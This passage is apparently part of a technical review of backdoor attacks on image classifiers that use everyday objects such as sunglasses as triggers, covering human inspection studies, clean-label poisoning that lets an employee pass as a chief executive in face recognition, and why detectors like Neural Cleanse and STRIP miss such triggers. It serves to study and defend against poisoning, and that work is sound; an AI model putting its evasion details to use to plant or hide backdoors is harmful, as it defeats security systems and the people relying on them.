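Nguyen and Tran used their warping attack to alter copies of 25 traffic sign pictures, then mixed the copies with the originals. After teaching 40 people how the attack works, they asked them to say whether each of the 50 images was genuine. People got 28.0% of the 2,000 answers wrong, compared with at most 7.7% for each of four older methods. They missed 38.6% of the warped images and wrongly suspected 17.4% of the clean ones.

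The two warped signs that Nguyen and Tran show as the easiest to catch had a circle that wasn't quite round and an edge that curved slightly. Dogs have few straight edges or perfect circles, so a warp may be harder to spot on them. Participants also had help that a real inspector would lack, because the test set included the original of every warped sign.

Wang and colleagues also used 40 people and explained the attacks to them beforehand. Each person judged 20 images per method, which gave 800 answers for each. For the older attacks, people again had to separate altered images from unaltered ones. For the researchers' own VSSC trigger, they saw ten pictures to which an image editor had added a harness, mixed with ten that had contained a harness all along, and had to say which were poisoned. They were wrong 51.3% of the time. They suspected 41.5% of the inserted harnesses and 44.0% of the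 real ones, so they could not tell them apart.

In a 2026 study of an invisible clean-label attack, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues briefed twenty people on typical triggers, then asked them to find the one poisoned image in groups of five. The participants judged 200 groups from each of three datasets and chose wrongly 80.22% of the time. The error rate was similar for tiny CIFAR-10 pictures (80.78%) and larger photographs of cars (79.45%).

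These error rates need different baselines. When half the images are altered, someone who guesses "altered" with probability $q$ misses a share $1-q$ of the altered images and wrongly suspects a share $q$ of the clean ones. The average is 50% whatever $q$ is. Someone who picks one image out of five at random is wrong 80% of the time. If $e$ is the observed error rate and $e_0$ the rate from guessing, a simple correction is

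$$s = 1 - \frac{e}{e_0},$$

which is 1 for a perfect inspector and 0 for one who guesses. The scores in the table are calculated from the published error rates.

| Study and trigger | Task | Wrong answers (%) | Wrong by guessing (%) | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran, warp | Altered or genuine | 28.0 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues, warp | Altered or genuine | 35.4 | 50 | 0.29 |
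| Wang and colleagues, Blended | Altered or genuine | 1.9 | 50 | 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues, VSSC harness | Inserted or real harness | 51.3 | 50 | −0.03 |
| Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, clean-label change | One altered image in five | 80.2 | 80 | 0.00 |

The correction accounts for chance but not for the difference in the questions. If Wang and colleagues had told people that the harness was the trigger and asked them to separate dogs with one from dogs without, almost every answer would presumably have been right. Their result shows that the editor can draw a convincing harness. Comparing 51.3% with 35.4% doesn't show that a visible trigger is harder to notice than a warp. The result also rests on ten edited pictures of an object that suits dogs particularly well, and Wang and colleagues concede that a red flower looks unrealistic on some pictures of vehicles.

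### How suspicious people are

A fourth study found much lower rates of suspicion on a different task. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers that separate real faces from computer-generated ones. Their triggers were features of the face itself: rough skin, a broad smile, or a broad smile on a younger face. They asked 22 people which images looked poisoned.

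| Images | Identified as poisoned (%) | Count out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.27 | 1 |
| Warp | 6.82 | 3 |
| Smile and younger face | 9.09 | 4 |
| Rough skin | 11.36 | 5 |
| Smile | 13.64 | 6 |
| White square in the corner | 61.36 | 27 |
| Hidden text (SSBA) | 88.64 | 39 |
| Cartoon blended in at 0.1 | 100 | 44 |

The counts were calculated from the percentages, which are all multiples of 1/44, so each person probably judged two images per method. The differences between the warp and the three facial features are too small to mean anything. The larger gaps are more informative. People flagged the hidden text, which its inventors call invisible, more often than a plain white square. Some may have mistaken the square for a harmless blemish, while the hidden text leaves faint marks across the face.

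Participants in Han and colleagues' test suspected the warp only 7% of the time, compared with 61% in Nguyen and Tran's test and 58% in Wang and colleagues'. They also suspected far fewer clean images. Han and colleagues don't mention teaching them what to look for, and people without that training may accept most images. Real inspectors are more likely to lack this training, unless they already suspect an attack.

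Participants in all three studies that included the blended cartoon almost always noticed it. They missed it 1.4%, 2.0% and 0% of the time, and the blend ratio was only 0.1 in the last two studies. These results are hard to reconcile with the benchmarks that list Blended as an invisible trigger.

All of these tests contained a far higher proportion of altered images than most real datasets would. Suppose that 1% of 50,000 images are warped and inspectors perform as well as Nguyen and Tran's participants. They would catch about 307 of the 500 warped images but also flag about 8,600 clean ones, so only one flagged image in 29 would be poisoned. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), which studies text rather than images, describes a small test closer to real conditions. Six doctoral students in machine learning checked 100 sentences, one of which was altered, without being told whether any were. Two of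 them found the altered sentence. The paper draws no conclusion from so few people, and notes that even one in a hundred is an artificially high proportion.

*SteganoBackdoor* also states that the students could not see the labels. None of the four image studies mentions showing labels, and the questions they describe are only about the pictures. Their results therefore show whether people notice altered pixels or odd objects, but not whether they would notice a wrong label.

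### Many people under one name

A wrong label is more likely to expose an attack when the trigger is visible. Suppose an inspector finds five photographs of different people under one man's name. With an invisible trigger, they look like five ordinary mistakes. If all five people are wearing the same sunglasses, the inspector can recognise both the attack and its trigger. Even if one photograph in ten showed somebody in sunglasses, the chance of five random labelling mistakes all doing so would be one in 100,000. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) likewise argue in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* that the mismatch between picture and label is easier to notice when every poisoned picture contains a visible object.

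Inspectors have a fair chance of finding such pictures if they look class by class. If a share $q$ of a class is poisoned, a random sample of $k$ pictures with that label contains at least one poisoned picture with probability about $1-(1-q)^k$. For the cats with a bug that Xiang, Miller and colleagues labelled "dog", $q$ is about 3%. An inspector who looked at 50 pictures from each of the ten classes, 500 in all, would have a 77% chance of finding one. The red flowers made up 43% of the pictures labelled "Maltese dog" at the lower poisoning rate, so an inspector who looked at five pictures from that class would have a 94% chance.

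Finding a poisoned picture is only useful if the inspector can tell that the label is wrong. With strangers' faces, the inspector has to compare each picture with others under the same name, and sunglasses hide part of the face. Wrong labels are even harder to spot in Han and colleagues' task, where the poisoned images are generated faces labelled "real". The classifier exists because people find good forgeries hard to recognise, so an attacker on such a task has little need to label poisoned images correctly. The trigger, a smile on a younger face, succeeded 99.3% of the time with fewer than 3% of the training images poisoned.

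### Keeping the label true

Dao and colleagues photographed the target person in the sunglasses and labelled the pictures with the correct name, but the attack had a success rate of 0.0%. The network can already recognise the target by the face, so it can classify these photos without learning anything about the glasses. When somebody else wears them, that person's face still determines the answer. The older method of Turner and colleagues, which first makes the pictures hard to classify, reached at most 12.6% in the same tests.

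An attacker can edit a visible feature into the training pictures and have it work as a trigger even though their labels are correct. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) uses unusual hairstyles in purple or green, and its attack succeeded 74 to 87% of the time on a face dataset. Dao and colleagues object that someone must also edit the test image. *Narcissus* reports a clean-label trigger that also works in the physical world, with less than 0.05% of the training set changed. But its trigger is a computed pattern, which Dao and colleagues consider too conspicuous to pass as an ordinary object.

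Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) set out to combine correct labels with an everyday object in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper. Their method keeps the object out of the training images. In their example, an employee wants the company's face-recognition system to identify them as the chief executive whenever they wear a certain pair of sunglasses. The attacker photographs the employee in the glasses and uses those photographs only as a guide for making small changes to some of the executive's ordinary portraits.

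The attacker alters the executive's portraits so that training on them has nearly the same effect on the network as training on the employee's photographs under the executive's name. One version, gradient matching, compares the directions in which the two sets of pictures would push the network's weights. Another, feature matching, makes the average features of the two sets similar. The altered portraits are correctly labeled and show no sunglasses, and the employee later wears a real pair.

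The table gives success rates in per cent when the developer retrains an entire pretrained network. The first two objects are triggers in face recognition. The other two appear with a cat that the attacker wants the network to classify as a koala or a red panda. Each attack used 26 to 30 poisoned images, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Attack | Sunglasses | Fake beard | Tennis ball | Phone |
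|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, object simply added | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wrong labels, object pasted in | 17.3 | 59.5 | 26.6 | 1.2 |
| Wrong labels, real photographs | 99.5 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 56.4 |
| Correct labels, feature matching | 99.3 | 100.0 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Correct labels, gradient matching | 99.1 | 100.0 | 75.3 | 61.5 |

Gradient matching did about as well as mislabelled photographs of the real object. Dao and colleagues say that it did better with the animals, but its lead there is small compared with the variation between runs. All the rates for the matching attacks may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used half of the photographs showing the trigger to compute the changes and then tested on all of them.

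An attacker who keeps the labels correct needs access to the training data, photographs of the source class with the object, and the design of the victim's network. Changes that Dao and colleagues computed on one design worked 81.5% of the time on that design with the tennis ball, but less than 1% of the time on three others. Computing the changes on all four designs at once raised the rate to between 87 and 94% on three of them and 37% on the last. The victim's design was always among the four, so this doesn't show that the attack would work on an unfamiliar one.

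The attack also alters pixels instead of mislabeling images. The experiments in the table allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, and Dao and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard cap often leaves visible noise on faces. They offer a smoother version, which worked about as well in the animal tests. When they amplified the changes, they could make out the shape of sunglasses on the portraits and several tennis balls on a koala. An inspector would need the original image to isolate the changes this way. The researchers describe their images as highly stealthy against human inspection, but their 2026 paper doesn't include a test with people.

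An attacker can make the changes fainter by altering more pictures. With the tennis ball, changes of up to 16 levels in a tenth of the target class succeeded 64.6% of the time, while changes of only 4 levels in a fifth of the class succeeded 68.9% of the time. The choice of pictures may also matter. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticise early clean-label attacks in *Wicked Oddities* for picking images at random, because some images contribute much more to the backdoor than others.

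Another drawback is that other people, or objects similar to the trigger, could set off the backdoor by accident, as the 2024 paper reports. If the classifier kept identifying strangers in glasses as the same executive, someone would soon investigate.

### Are visible triggers easy to catch?

The claim that people easily catch visible triggers is well supported for crude triggers, such as a patch of noise or a blended cartoon, which look wrong whatever the image's label. The claim is also reasonable for mislabelled pictures in a dataset with a few familiar classes, where checking a few hundred pictures is enough to be useful and people can spot the pattern from the object the mislabelled pictures share.

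But the claim holds only if somebody has the training pictures and compares them with their labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels match the pictures, so even someone who compares them would find no mismatch. No study described here gave people a folder of labelled pictures, some poisoned with an everyday object, and measured how many people noticed. That experiment would test the claim much more directly than asking whether a harness is real.

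Once the system is in use, the pictures have no labels to check. A guard beside the camera has no reason to object to an employee's sunglasses. The guard might notice the error if the screen then showed the chief executive's name, but many doors have no guard, and a system that only unlocks the door may not display a name.

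## Why many detectors miss everyday objects

A program can check every picture in a dataset, search a trained network for triggers, or test each new image as it arrives, which would take a person far too long. The two simplest checks, counting labels and discarding the images furthest from the average, failed against the 2017 attacks that used glasses as a trigger. Later detectors analyze how a trained network responds to the pictures.

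Wenger and colleagues ran four of these detectors on their networks with real objects as triggers, using the inventors' code and a poisoning rate of 25%. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* later applied the same four to relabelled photographs of jeans, chairs and other objects. In the table, the Neural Cleanse column gives the percentage of backdoored networks that the method flagged, and the other columns give the percentage of images with the trigger that each method caught.

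| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |
| Relabelled photographs, average | 16 | 65 | 10 | 4 |

### Neural Cleanse

To use Neural Cleanse, a defender needs the finished network and some clean images, but not the training data. The defender takes each class $t$ in turn as a possible target and searches for one mask and one pattern that send images from all the other classes to it:

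$$\min_{m,\,v} \; \sum_{x \in X_t} L\big(f_\theta(x \odot (1-m) + v \odot m),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

Here $X_t$ is a set of clean images from every class except $t$. The expression inside $f_\theta$ is the attacker's mask formula, except that the mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the search can adjust them gradually. The norm $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of those values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask.

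A big enough pattern can push images into any class, since it could simply cover them with a picture of a dog. A backdoor offers a shortcut, so the mask for the target class should be much smaller than the others. Let $M_t$ be the size of the mask found for class $t$, and $\tilde{M}$ the median size over all classes. The outlier test computes

$$A_t = \frac{\tilde{M} - M_t}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_c\, |M_c - \tilde{M}|}$$

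and flags the network if any class scores above 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.

Suppose nine classes need masks of 55, 58, 60, 61, 62, 64, 65, 68 and 70 pixels. If the tenth needs only 12, the median is 61.5, the denominator is about 5.2 and the tenth class scores 9.5. If it needs 52, it scores 1.8 and the detector does not flag the network. The detector can therefore miss a trigger that works only when it covers much of the picture, even though people can easily see it.

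The objective also assumes that the trigger works on every class. An attacker who pastes bugs only onto cats doesn't need the bug to work on ships. The search may then find no small pattern that makes the classifier label images from all the other classes as "dog", unless the backdoor also works on those classes. Xiang and colleagues expected Neural Cleanse to fail on their nine single-source attacks for this reason. Neural Cleanse caught only the butterfly and the tennis ball.

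They adjusted $\lambda$ and the other settings for each attack until the search found a small mask that sent 90% of the images to the true target class. If $\lambda$ was too large, the mask stayed small but sent too few images to that class, and if it was too small, the search returned a sprawling pattern unrelated to the real trigger. This made the test generous, because a real defender doesn't know the target class and couldn't tune the method this way.

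Wenger and colleagues photographed all ten volunteers with each object, so their backdoors worked on every class and the single-source explanation doesn't apply. Neural Cleanse still flagged only one of the ten sunglasses networks and none of the bandana networks. Both objects cover much of the face, which fits the argument about size. But size doesn't explain the results for the tattoos, which were small. Neural Cleanse never flagged the tattoo networks, though it flagged six of the ten networks with dots. Its search uses one pattern in one fixed position for every picture, and perhaps such a pattern can imitate plain coloured dots more easily than a detailed drawing on a face that turns. The outlier test is also rather coarse with only ten classes.

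### Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering

These two methods look for poisoned images in the training set. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then records the features $h(x)$ that the network computes for each image just before its last layer. Both methods examine one label at a time. Among the images labelled "dog", real dogs should produce different features from cats with a bug, even though the network classifies them all as dogs.

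Activation Clustering splits the images with a given label into two groups with similar features, and normally treats a distinctly smaller group as suspicious. Spectral Signatures finds the direction $w$ in which the features of the class vary most and gives each image the score

$$s_i = \big(w \cdot (h(x_i) - \bar{h})\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average over the class. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network on the rest.

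Both need the trigger to leave a distinct mark on the features. Wenger and colleagues argue that a real object doesn't leave one, because the network may already have learned features for such objects from ordinary photographs. To measure the overlap, they computed the correlation between neuron activity on clean images and on images with a trigger object. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same neurons were more or less active in both cases, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

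| Layer | Dots | Sunglasses | Tattoo, outline | Tattoo, filled in | White tape | Bandana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Last fully connected | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper describes them once as coming from its backdoored networks and once as coming from a single network with a sunglasses backdoor. If the second description is right, only the sunglasses column shows what a trigger does, and it has the lowest correlations. A correlation of 0.33 is low enough that a detector could still find a usable difference. There are also no matching figures for a digital patch, so it is unclear whether real objects overlap more. The detectors compare poisoned pictures with clean pictures of the target person, so an overlap with clean pictures in general is only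 indirect evidence.

The set-up offers another explanation for the poor results. Suppose a share $q$ of the images with the target label are poisoned, and that their features lie a distance $\Delta$ from those of the clean ones along the direction $w$. The class average then lies at a distance $q\Delta$ from the clean images and $(1-q)\Delta$ from the poisoned ones. Ignoring the ordinary spread within each group, the scores are

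$$s_{\text{clean}} = q^2\Delta^2, \qquad s_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-q)^2\Delta^2.$$

For the cats with a bug, $q$ is about 3% and a poisoned image scores roughly a thousand times as high as a clean one. But with ten equally large classes and a poisoning rate of 25%, $q$ is about 77%. The clean images are then the minority and score eleven times as high as the poisoned ones, so Spectral Signatures would remove the clean images first. Activation Clustering would make the same mistake because it flags the smaller group, which is now the clean one.

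Its results are consistent with this. It wrongly flagged 58 to 74% of the clean images and caught on average only 41 to 54% of the poisoned ones. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, where about 71% of the target class was poisoned, it caught only 10% of the poisoned images. Spectral Signatures caught 65% there, which fits less well unless it was discarding a large part of the class anyway.

So these experiments don't separate the effect of using an everyday object from the effect of poisoning most of a class. An object could still defeat both methods at a low poisoning rate. The gap contributes $q(1-q)\Delta^2$ to the variance of the features, and if $q$ and $\Delta$ are both small, ordinary differences between dogs can easily contribute more. The direction $w$ then follows, say, the difference between puppies and adult dogs, and the scores are useless for finding bugs.

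Catching some of the poisoned images barely reduced attack success in either study. When Wenger and colleagues removed the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. If the method removes 43% of their roughly 143 poisoned images and no clean ones, about 80 remain, or 16% of the training set, which is still within the range they had found sufficient for an attack. With the relabelled photographs, removing the flagged images and retraining reduced success by only 4% on average.

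### STRIP

STRIP checks images as they reach the finished network. The defender mixes the incoming image $x$ with $N$ random clean images $z_j$, for example in equal parts, and measures how much the answers vary:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_c p_c\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}z_j\right) \log p_c\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}z_j\right),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. A mixture of two ordinary faces should leave the network unsure, which makes the entropy $H$ high. If the image contains a strong trigger, the network should keep choosing the target whatever the other picture shows, and $H$ stays close to 0. An unusually low value therefore raises the alarm.

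The test works only if the trigger survives being mixed with another image. A patch of pure black and white pixels usually does. But sunglasses become half transparent and lose half their contrast with the skin, and the other person's eyes and nose show through. Wenger and colleagues found that the network's predictions then varied, as they would for a clean image.

They set the threshold so that STRIP would raise a false alarm on 5% of clean images. At that setting it caught 41% of the images with sunglasses and 11% of those with the outlined tattoo. Both rates are better than chance, and a 41% risk of detection per attempt is not negligible for someone who needs several attempts at a guarded door. But the rate varied widely between target people, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points for the sunglasses. STRIP caught only 4% of the relabelled photographs, about what false alarms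 alone would produce.

A backdoor with a single source class should be even harder for STRIP to detect, because mixing a cat with a ship weakens the cat as well as the bug. But training with faint glasses may make a backdoor easier for STRIP to detect, since a network that has learned to respond to glasses blended in at 0.2 should also respond to a half-transparent pair. Wenger and colleagues poisoned their networks with photographs of solid objects, so their figures don't cover that case.

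### Blurring the image

In another live check, borrowed from work on adversarial examples, the defender blurs each incoming image slightly and raises an alarm if the predicted label changes. Blurring should destroy the attack but leave the main subject recognisable. Xiang and colleagues tried two filters, which replace each pixel with either the average or the median of a small block. The blocks were two pixels by two for the first eight attacks and ten by ten for the larger celebrity photographs. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted label changed.

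| Object | Average filter, clean | Average filter, triggered | Median filter, clean | Median filter, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 19.1 | 36.7 | 17.1 | 41.3 |
| Butterfly | 20.3 | 87.4 | 17.9 | 90.3 |
| Rainbow | 21.0 | 71.4 | 17.8 | 63.2 |
| Bug and butterfly | 21.4 | 89.0 | 17.4 | 80.1 |
| Gas tank | 21.3 | 73.9 | 19.5 | 60.5 |
| Marmot | 28.6 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 8.0 |
| Tennis ball | 12.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 6.0 |
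| Bullet holes | 6.4 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 18.5 |
| Sunglasses | 27.7 | 40.0 | 27.9 | 13.4 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the method largely fails. That is a little harsh for four of the nine objects, where blurring changed the answer on triggered images at least three times as often as on clean ones. But for the marmot and the tennis ball, blurring changed the answer more often on clean images than on triggered ones, so a changed answer would be mild evidence that the image was clean. The same was true of the median filter with the sunglasses.

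Even the butterfly result would be hard to use. If one image in a thousand contains a butterfly, the average filter raises about 230 false alarms for every true one. A developer could reduce these by training the network to classify blurred images correctly, but the backdoor would then probably work on blurred images too. A larger filter might catch more triggers, as Xiang and colleagues note, but it would also raise more false alarms.

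### Repairing the network

Some defences, such as Fine-Pruning, try to remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one. The defender runs a trained network on clean images, removes the neurons that are least active, and then retrains the remaining network on clean data. This assumes that some neurons serve only the backdoor and stay inactive until the trigger appears.

When the trigger is an everyday object, the backdoor is less likely to rely on neurons that clean images don't use. A neuron that responds to a rounded, brightly coloured shape may help the network recognise a tennis ball, but also ordinary animals. When Xiang and colleagues removed neurons from the second-to-last layer of their nine networks, accuracy on clean images generally fell before the attack weakened, except when the trigger was the gas tank or the bullet holes. They also object that the method doesn't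 show whether an attack took place, and that it removes neurons even from networks that have no backdoor.

Wang and colleagues got much better results with Fine-Pruning, even though their generated flowers and harnesses differed from picture to picture. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a notable one is that Xiang and colleagues describe only the pruning, while Wang and colleagues also give a learning rate, which means they retrained the network. Truong and colleagues had already shown that a few passes through clean data can remove most of a backdoor, so the retraining may explain much of the difference in results.

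Wang and colleagues tested four other defences on the same networks:

- Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) acts during training. It singles out the images that the network learns suspiciously fast, then trains the network to unlearn them.
- Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) disturbs the neurons' weights slightly and removes the neurons whose disturbance most easily causes errors.
- A method that Wang and colleagues call DDE removes neurons whose inputs have an unusual statistical distribution.
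- i-BAU repeatedly searches for a change that fools the network on many images at once, and retrains the network to resist it.

The next table shows attack success rates (%) for ResNet-18 on the dog photographs, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The grid is the BadNets trigger.

| Defence | Red flower | Harness | Grid | Clean accuracy, flower / harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 90 | 100 | 89 / 90 |
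| ABL | 65 | 74 | 2 | 83 / 82 |
| ANP | 16 | 60 | 0 | 82 / 86 |
| DDE | 88 | 87 | 5 | 87 / 89 |
| Fine-Pruning | 18 | 26 | 6 | 81 / 79 |
| i-BAU | 16 | 1 | 1 | 82 / 79 |

All five defences nearly eliminated the grid backdoor, but all except i-BAU left a much stronger backdoor when the trigger was an object. ABL may have struggled because models take longer to learn flowers of many shapes and sizes than an identical patch, so they don't learn the poisoned images noticeably faster than the clean ones. Still, everyday objects don't defeat defences in general, since i-BAU almost removed the harness backdoor and three of the five defences reduced the flower trigger's success rate to less than a fifth.

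Everyday objects aren't always harder to remove than invisible triggers. DDE left SSBA's hidden text at 99% and WaNet's warp at 98%, both higher than the flower or the harness. Fine-Pruning left the hidden text at 22%, between the flower and the harness. In these results, the main difference is often between a simple repeated patch and all other triggers, and visibility explains only part of it.

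When a defence cut an object's success rate as a trigger below 30%, clean accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points, which many owners would not accept for a network that might not have a backdoor. The repaired networks also didn't fully recover their accuracy on pictures with the trigger. After i-BAU, the network classified only 1% of the dogs with a harness as the target breed, but only 51% as the correct breed. Some of the remaining errors may come from changes the image editor made to the dogs.

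### Defences since 2025

Some of these older conclusions need updating. In 2020 Xiang and colleagues knew of no published method for detecting backdoor triggers in images sent to a classifier already in use, although STRIP had appeared the year before. They recommended checking the trained network instead. A 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes several methods that check incoming images. Some damage the image in controlled ways and measure how consistent the classifier's answers remain, some try to reconstruct the trigger from a suspicious image, and others guarantee a limit on false alarms.

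According to the survey, checks of this kind slow a system down, and a trigger that withstands the transformations can get past them. Everyday objects such as Wang and colleagues' red flower, which survived distortion well, may well do so. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) uses the same robustness to find triggers, treating an object as suspicious if the detector's confidence in it stays high whatever the background.

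Abbasi and colleagues also rate the older methods more highly than the tests on real objects would suggest. They consider filters based on a network's internal activity effective against many mislabelled, patch-like triggers. They say tools that reconstruct triggers work on patches that an attacker reuses but struggle with triggers that change from image to image. The generated flowers change in this way. But the pasted bug was identical in every picture, and Neural Cleanse missed it even with favourable settings, so reuse alone doesn't make a trigger easy to find. The number of source classes and the area the object covers also matter.

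Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's 2026 method, which replaces parts of a picture with generated background, avoids several of these assumptions. It works on one picture at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many classes the backdoor affects or whether the object shares neurons with ordinary pictures. It is weakest against large objects, especially on faces. Even if a bandana fell within the method's size limit, replacing it would also remove much of what the network needs to recognise the wearer.

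## Detectors that search for a visible object

Neural Cleanse searches for one small pattern that works on every class, so it easily misses an object the attacker added to pictures of a single class. Xiang and colleagues built a detector for this case. The defender needs the trained network with its weights and some clean, labelled images of every class, but none of the training data. Such a defender might have installed an app with a built-in classifier or inherited an old system whose training data is lost.

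The same group already had a detector for invisible triggers, which Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) describe in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. For each pair of a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, the defender looks for the smallest perturbation $u$ that sends most of the source images to the target:

$$\min_u \|u\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+u)) = t \ \text{ for a large share of } x \in D_s.$$

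$D_s$ is the defender's set of clean images from class $s$, and $f_\theta$ is the predicted class. If an attacker has linked two classes with a faint trigger, a perturbation that imitates the trigger will be enough to change the prediction from one class to the other, and its norm will be unusually small compared with the norms for other class pairs.

This doesn't work for objects, because their norm isn't small. A dark bug on a pale wall changes some pixels by 0.7. Even if a defender recovered the exact bug, its norm might be no smaller than that of the patterns for innocent pairs. The search is also harder. With an invisible trigger, it can start from zero everywhere and grow gradually, but with an object the defender has to find the mask as well as the pattern. A poor starting point can lead to a sprawling pattern unrelated to the trigger.

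Later measurements support this. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tested the small-perturbation method on CIFAR-10 networks, 30 for each type of attack. The method detected the attack and identified the correct target class in 93 to 100% of the networks with additive triggers, but in 13 to 23% of those with pasted patches. It also wrongly flagged 23% of the clean networks.

### A fixed square for each pair of classes

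Xiang and colleagues fix the mask in advance, so the defender doesn't need to recover the object's outline. The defender chooses a small square in one place and works out how much misclassification the best possible pattern in that square could cause. This is reasonable because a backdoor trained with varied positions responds to its object almost anywhere, and often to only part of it. A small square in a corner should therefore have room for a pattern that sets off the backdoor, while a pattern that causes misclassification between two classes no attacker has linked should need much more room.

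Let $M_w$ be the mask for a square $w$ pixels wide. For each pair $(s,t)$, the defender looks for the contents that make the network most confident in the target class:

$$v^*_{stw} = \arg\max_v \sum_{x \in D_s} p_t\big(x \odot (1-M_w) + v \odot M_w\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to class $t$. Only the pixels inside the square change, and they are the same for every image. The set $D_s$ contains only images that the network classifies correctly without the square.

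The defender then pastes the finished square onto the source images and records the share that move to the target class:

$$\rho_{stw} = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\, \#\big\{x \in D_s : f_\theta\big(x \odot (1-M_w) + v^*_{stw} \odot M_w\big) = t\big\}.$$

This is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. The search uses probabilities instead because they change smoothly as the pixels change. The fraction stays constant until an image switches class and then jumps, so it doesn't show an optimiser how to adjust the pixels.

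The defender repeats this for $L$ different widths, averages the fractions for each pair and takes the largest average:

$$\bar{\rho}_{st} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_w \rho_{stw}, \qquad \rho^* = \max_{(s,t)} \bar{\rho}_{st}.$$

If $\rho^*$ exceeds a threshold $\pi$, the detector flags the network and reports the pair with the largest average as the attacker's source and target. Knowing the target helps someone who has no replacement for the network, because they can still trust its predictions of the other classes.

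Suppose five squares of increasing size make the network classify 62, 85, 95, 99 and 100% of cat images as "dog", an average of 88%. If the next-highest pair of classes gives 5, 12, 24, 40 and 58%, its average is 28%. With a threshold of 70%, the detector would flag the network and identify "cat" and "dog" as the affected pair.

### How the cost grows

The widths run from 8% to 22% of the image's width. For 32-by-32 images, these limits are 2.56 and 7.04 pixels, so the defender tries widths of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The largest square covers 49 of the 1,024 pixels, or just under 5%. With ten classes there are $10 \times 9 = 90$ pairs, since turning cats into dogs is a different search from turning dogs into cats. The defender tries five widths for each pair, which makes 450 optimisations.

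For CIFAR-10, each optimisation made 100 passes through 200 images, and all the optimisations together processed 9 million images. Training the network took 200 passes through 50,000 images, or 10 million. The check therefore took about as much computation as training, though the defender in the threat model lacks the resources to train a network. Xiang and colleagues note that fewer passes would have been enough.

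With $K$ classes, the number of optimisations is $K(K-1)L$, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of classes.

| Classes | Pairs | Optimisations with five widths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 450 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 4,995,000 |

The older small-perturbation method also checks the pairs one by one, but runs only one search per pair. Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured 343 seconds for a ten-class network on a fast graphics card. At the same speed per pair, 1,000 classes would take 44 days, before allowing for larger images and several widths. For datasets with 43 or more classes, they searched once per target class instead of once per pair. Xiang and colleagues leave a faster version of their own detector to future work.

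### Nine attacks and nine clean networks

Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on their nine attacks with pasted objects, including the bug and the sunglasses. They also ran it on a clean network of the same design for each attack. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated all the backdoored networks from all the clean ones, and the pair with the largest average was always the one the attacker had used. Neural Cleanse had detected only two of the nine attacks.

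The square doesn't have to be large enough to contain the whole object. The detector found the rainbow, which is far larger than the square, and the scattered bullet holes. Heavily cropped bullet holes had mostly failed as a trigger, but the optimiser isn't limited to pieces of the original trigger. It can put whatever features the network responds to into a few pixels, even if the result doesn't look like a bullet hole.

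The position of the square mattered little in the one case they checked. They had used the top left corner throughout, but when they repeated the search for the butterfly in each of the other three corners, the gap between the backdoored and clean networks was large every time. The detector also caught three further attacks that used all nine non-target classes as sources, as expected, since a single conspicuous pair is enough for it to flag a network.

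These are good results on a small sample. The detector raised no false alarms on nine clean networks, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% (at 95% confidence). The range from 0.6 to 0.8 comes from the same 18 networks, so it may not suit other datasets.

### When the search goes wrong

The detector is less reliable when the defender has few clean images. It is easier to find a pattern that makes a network misclassify five pictures of cats than one that works on 200, so with few images even a clean network produces high fractions. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of images for the bug attack and found a clear gap between the clean and backdoored networks only with more than ten per class. For the celebrity faces they had nine images per person, and the clean network's fraction climbed quickly towards 1 as the square grew, though the backdoored network still stood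 out.

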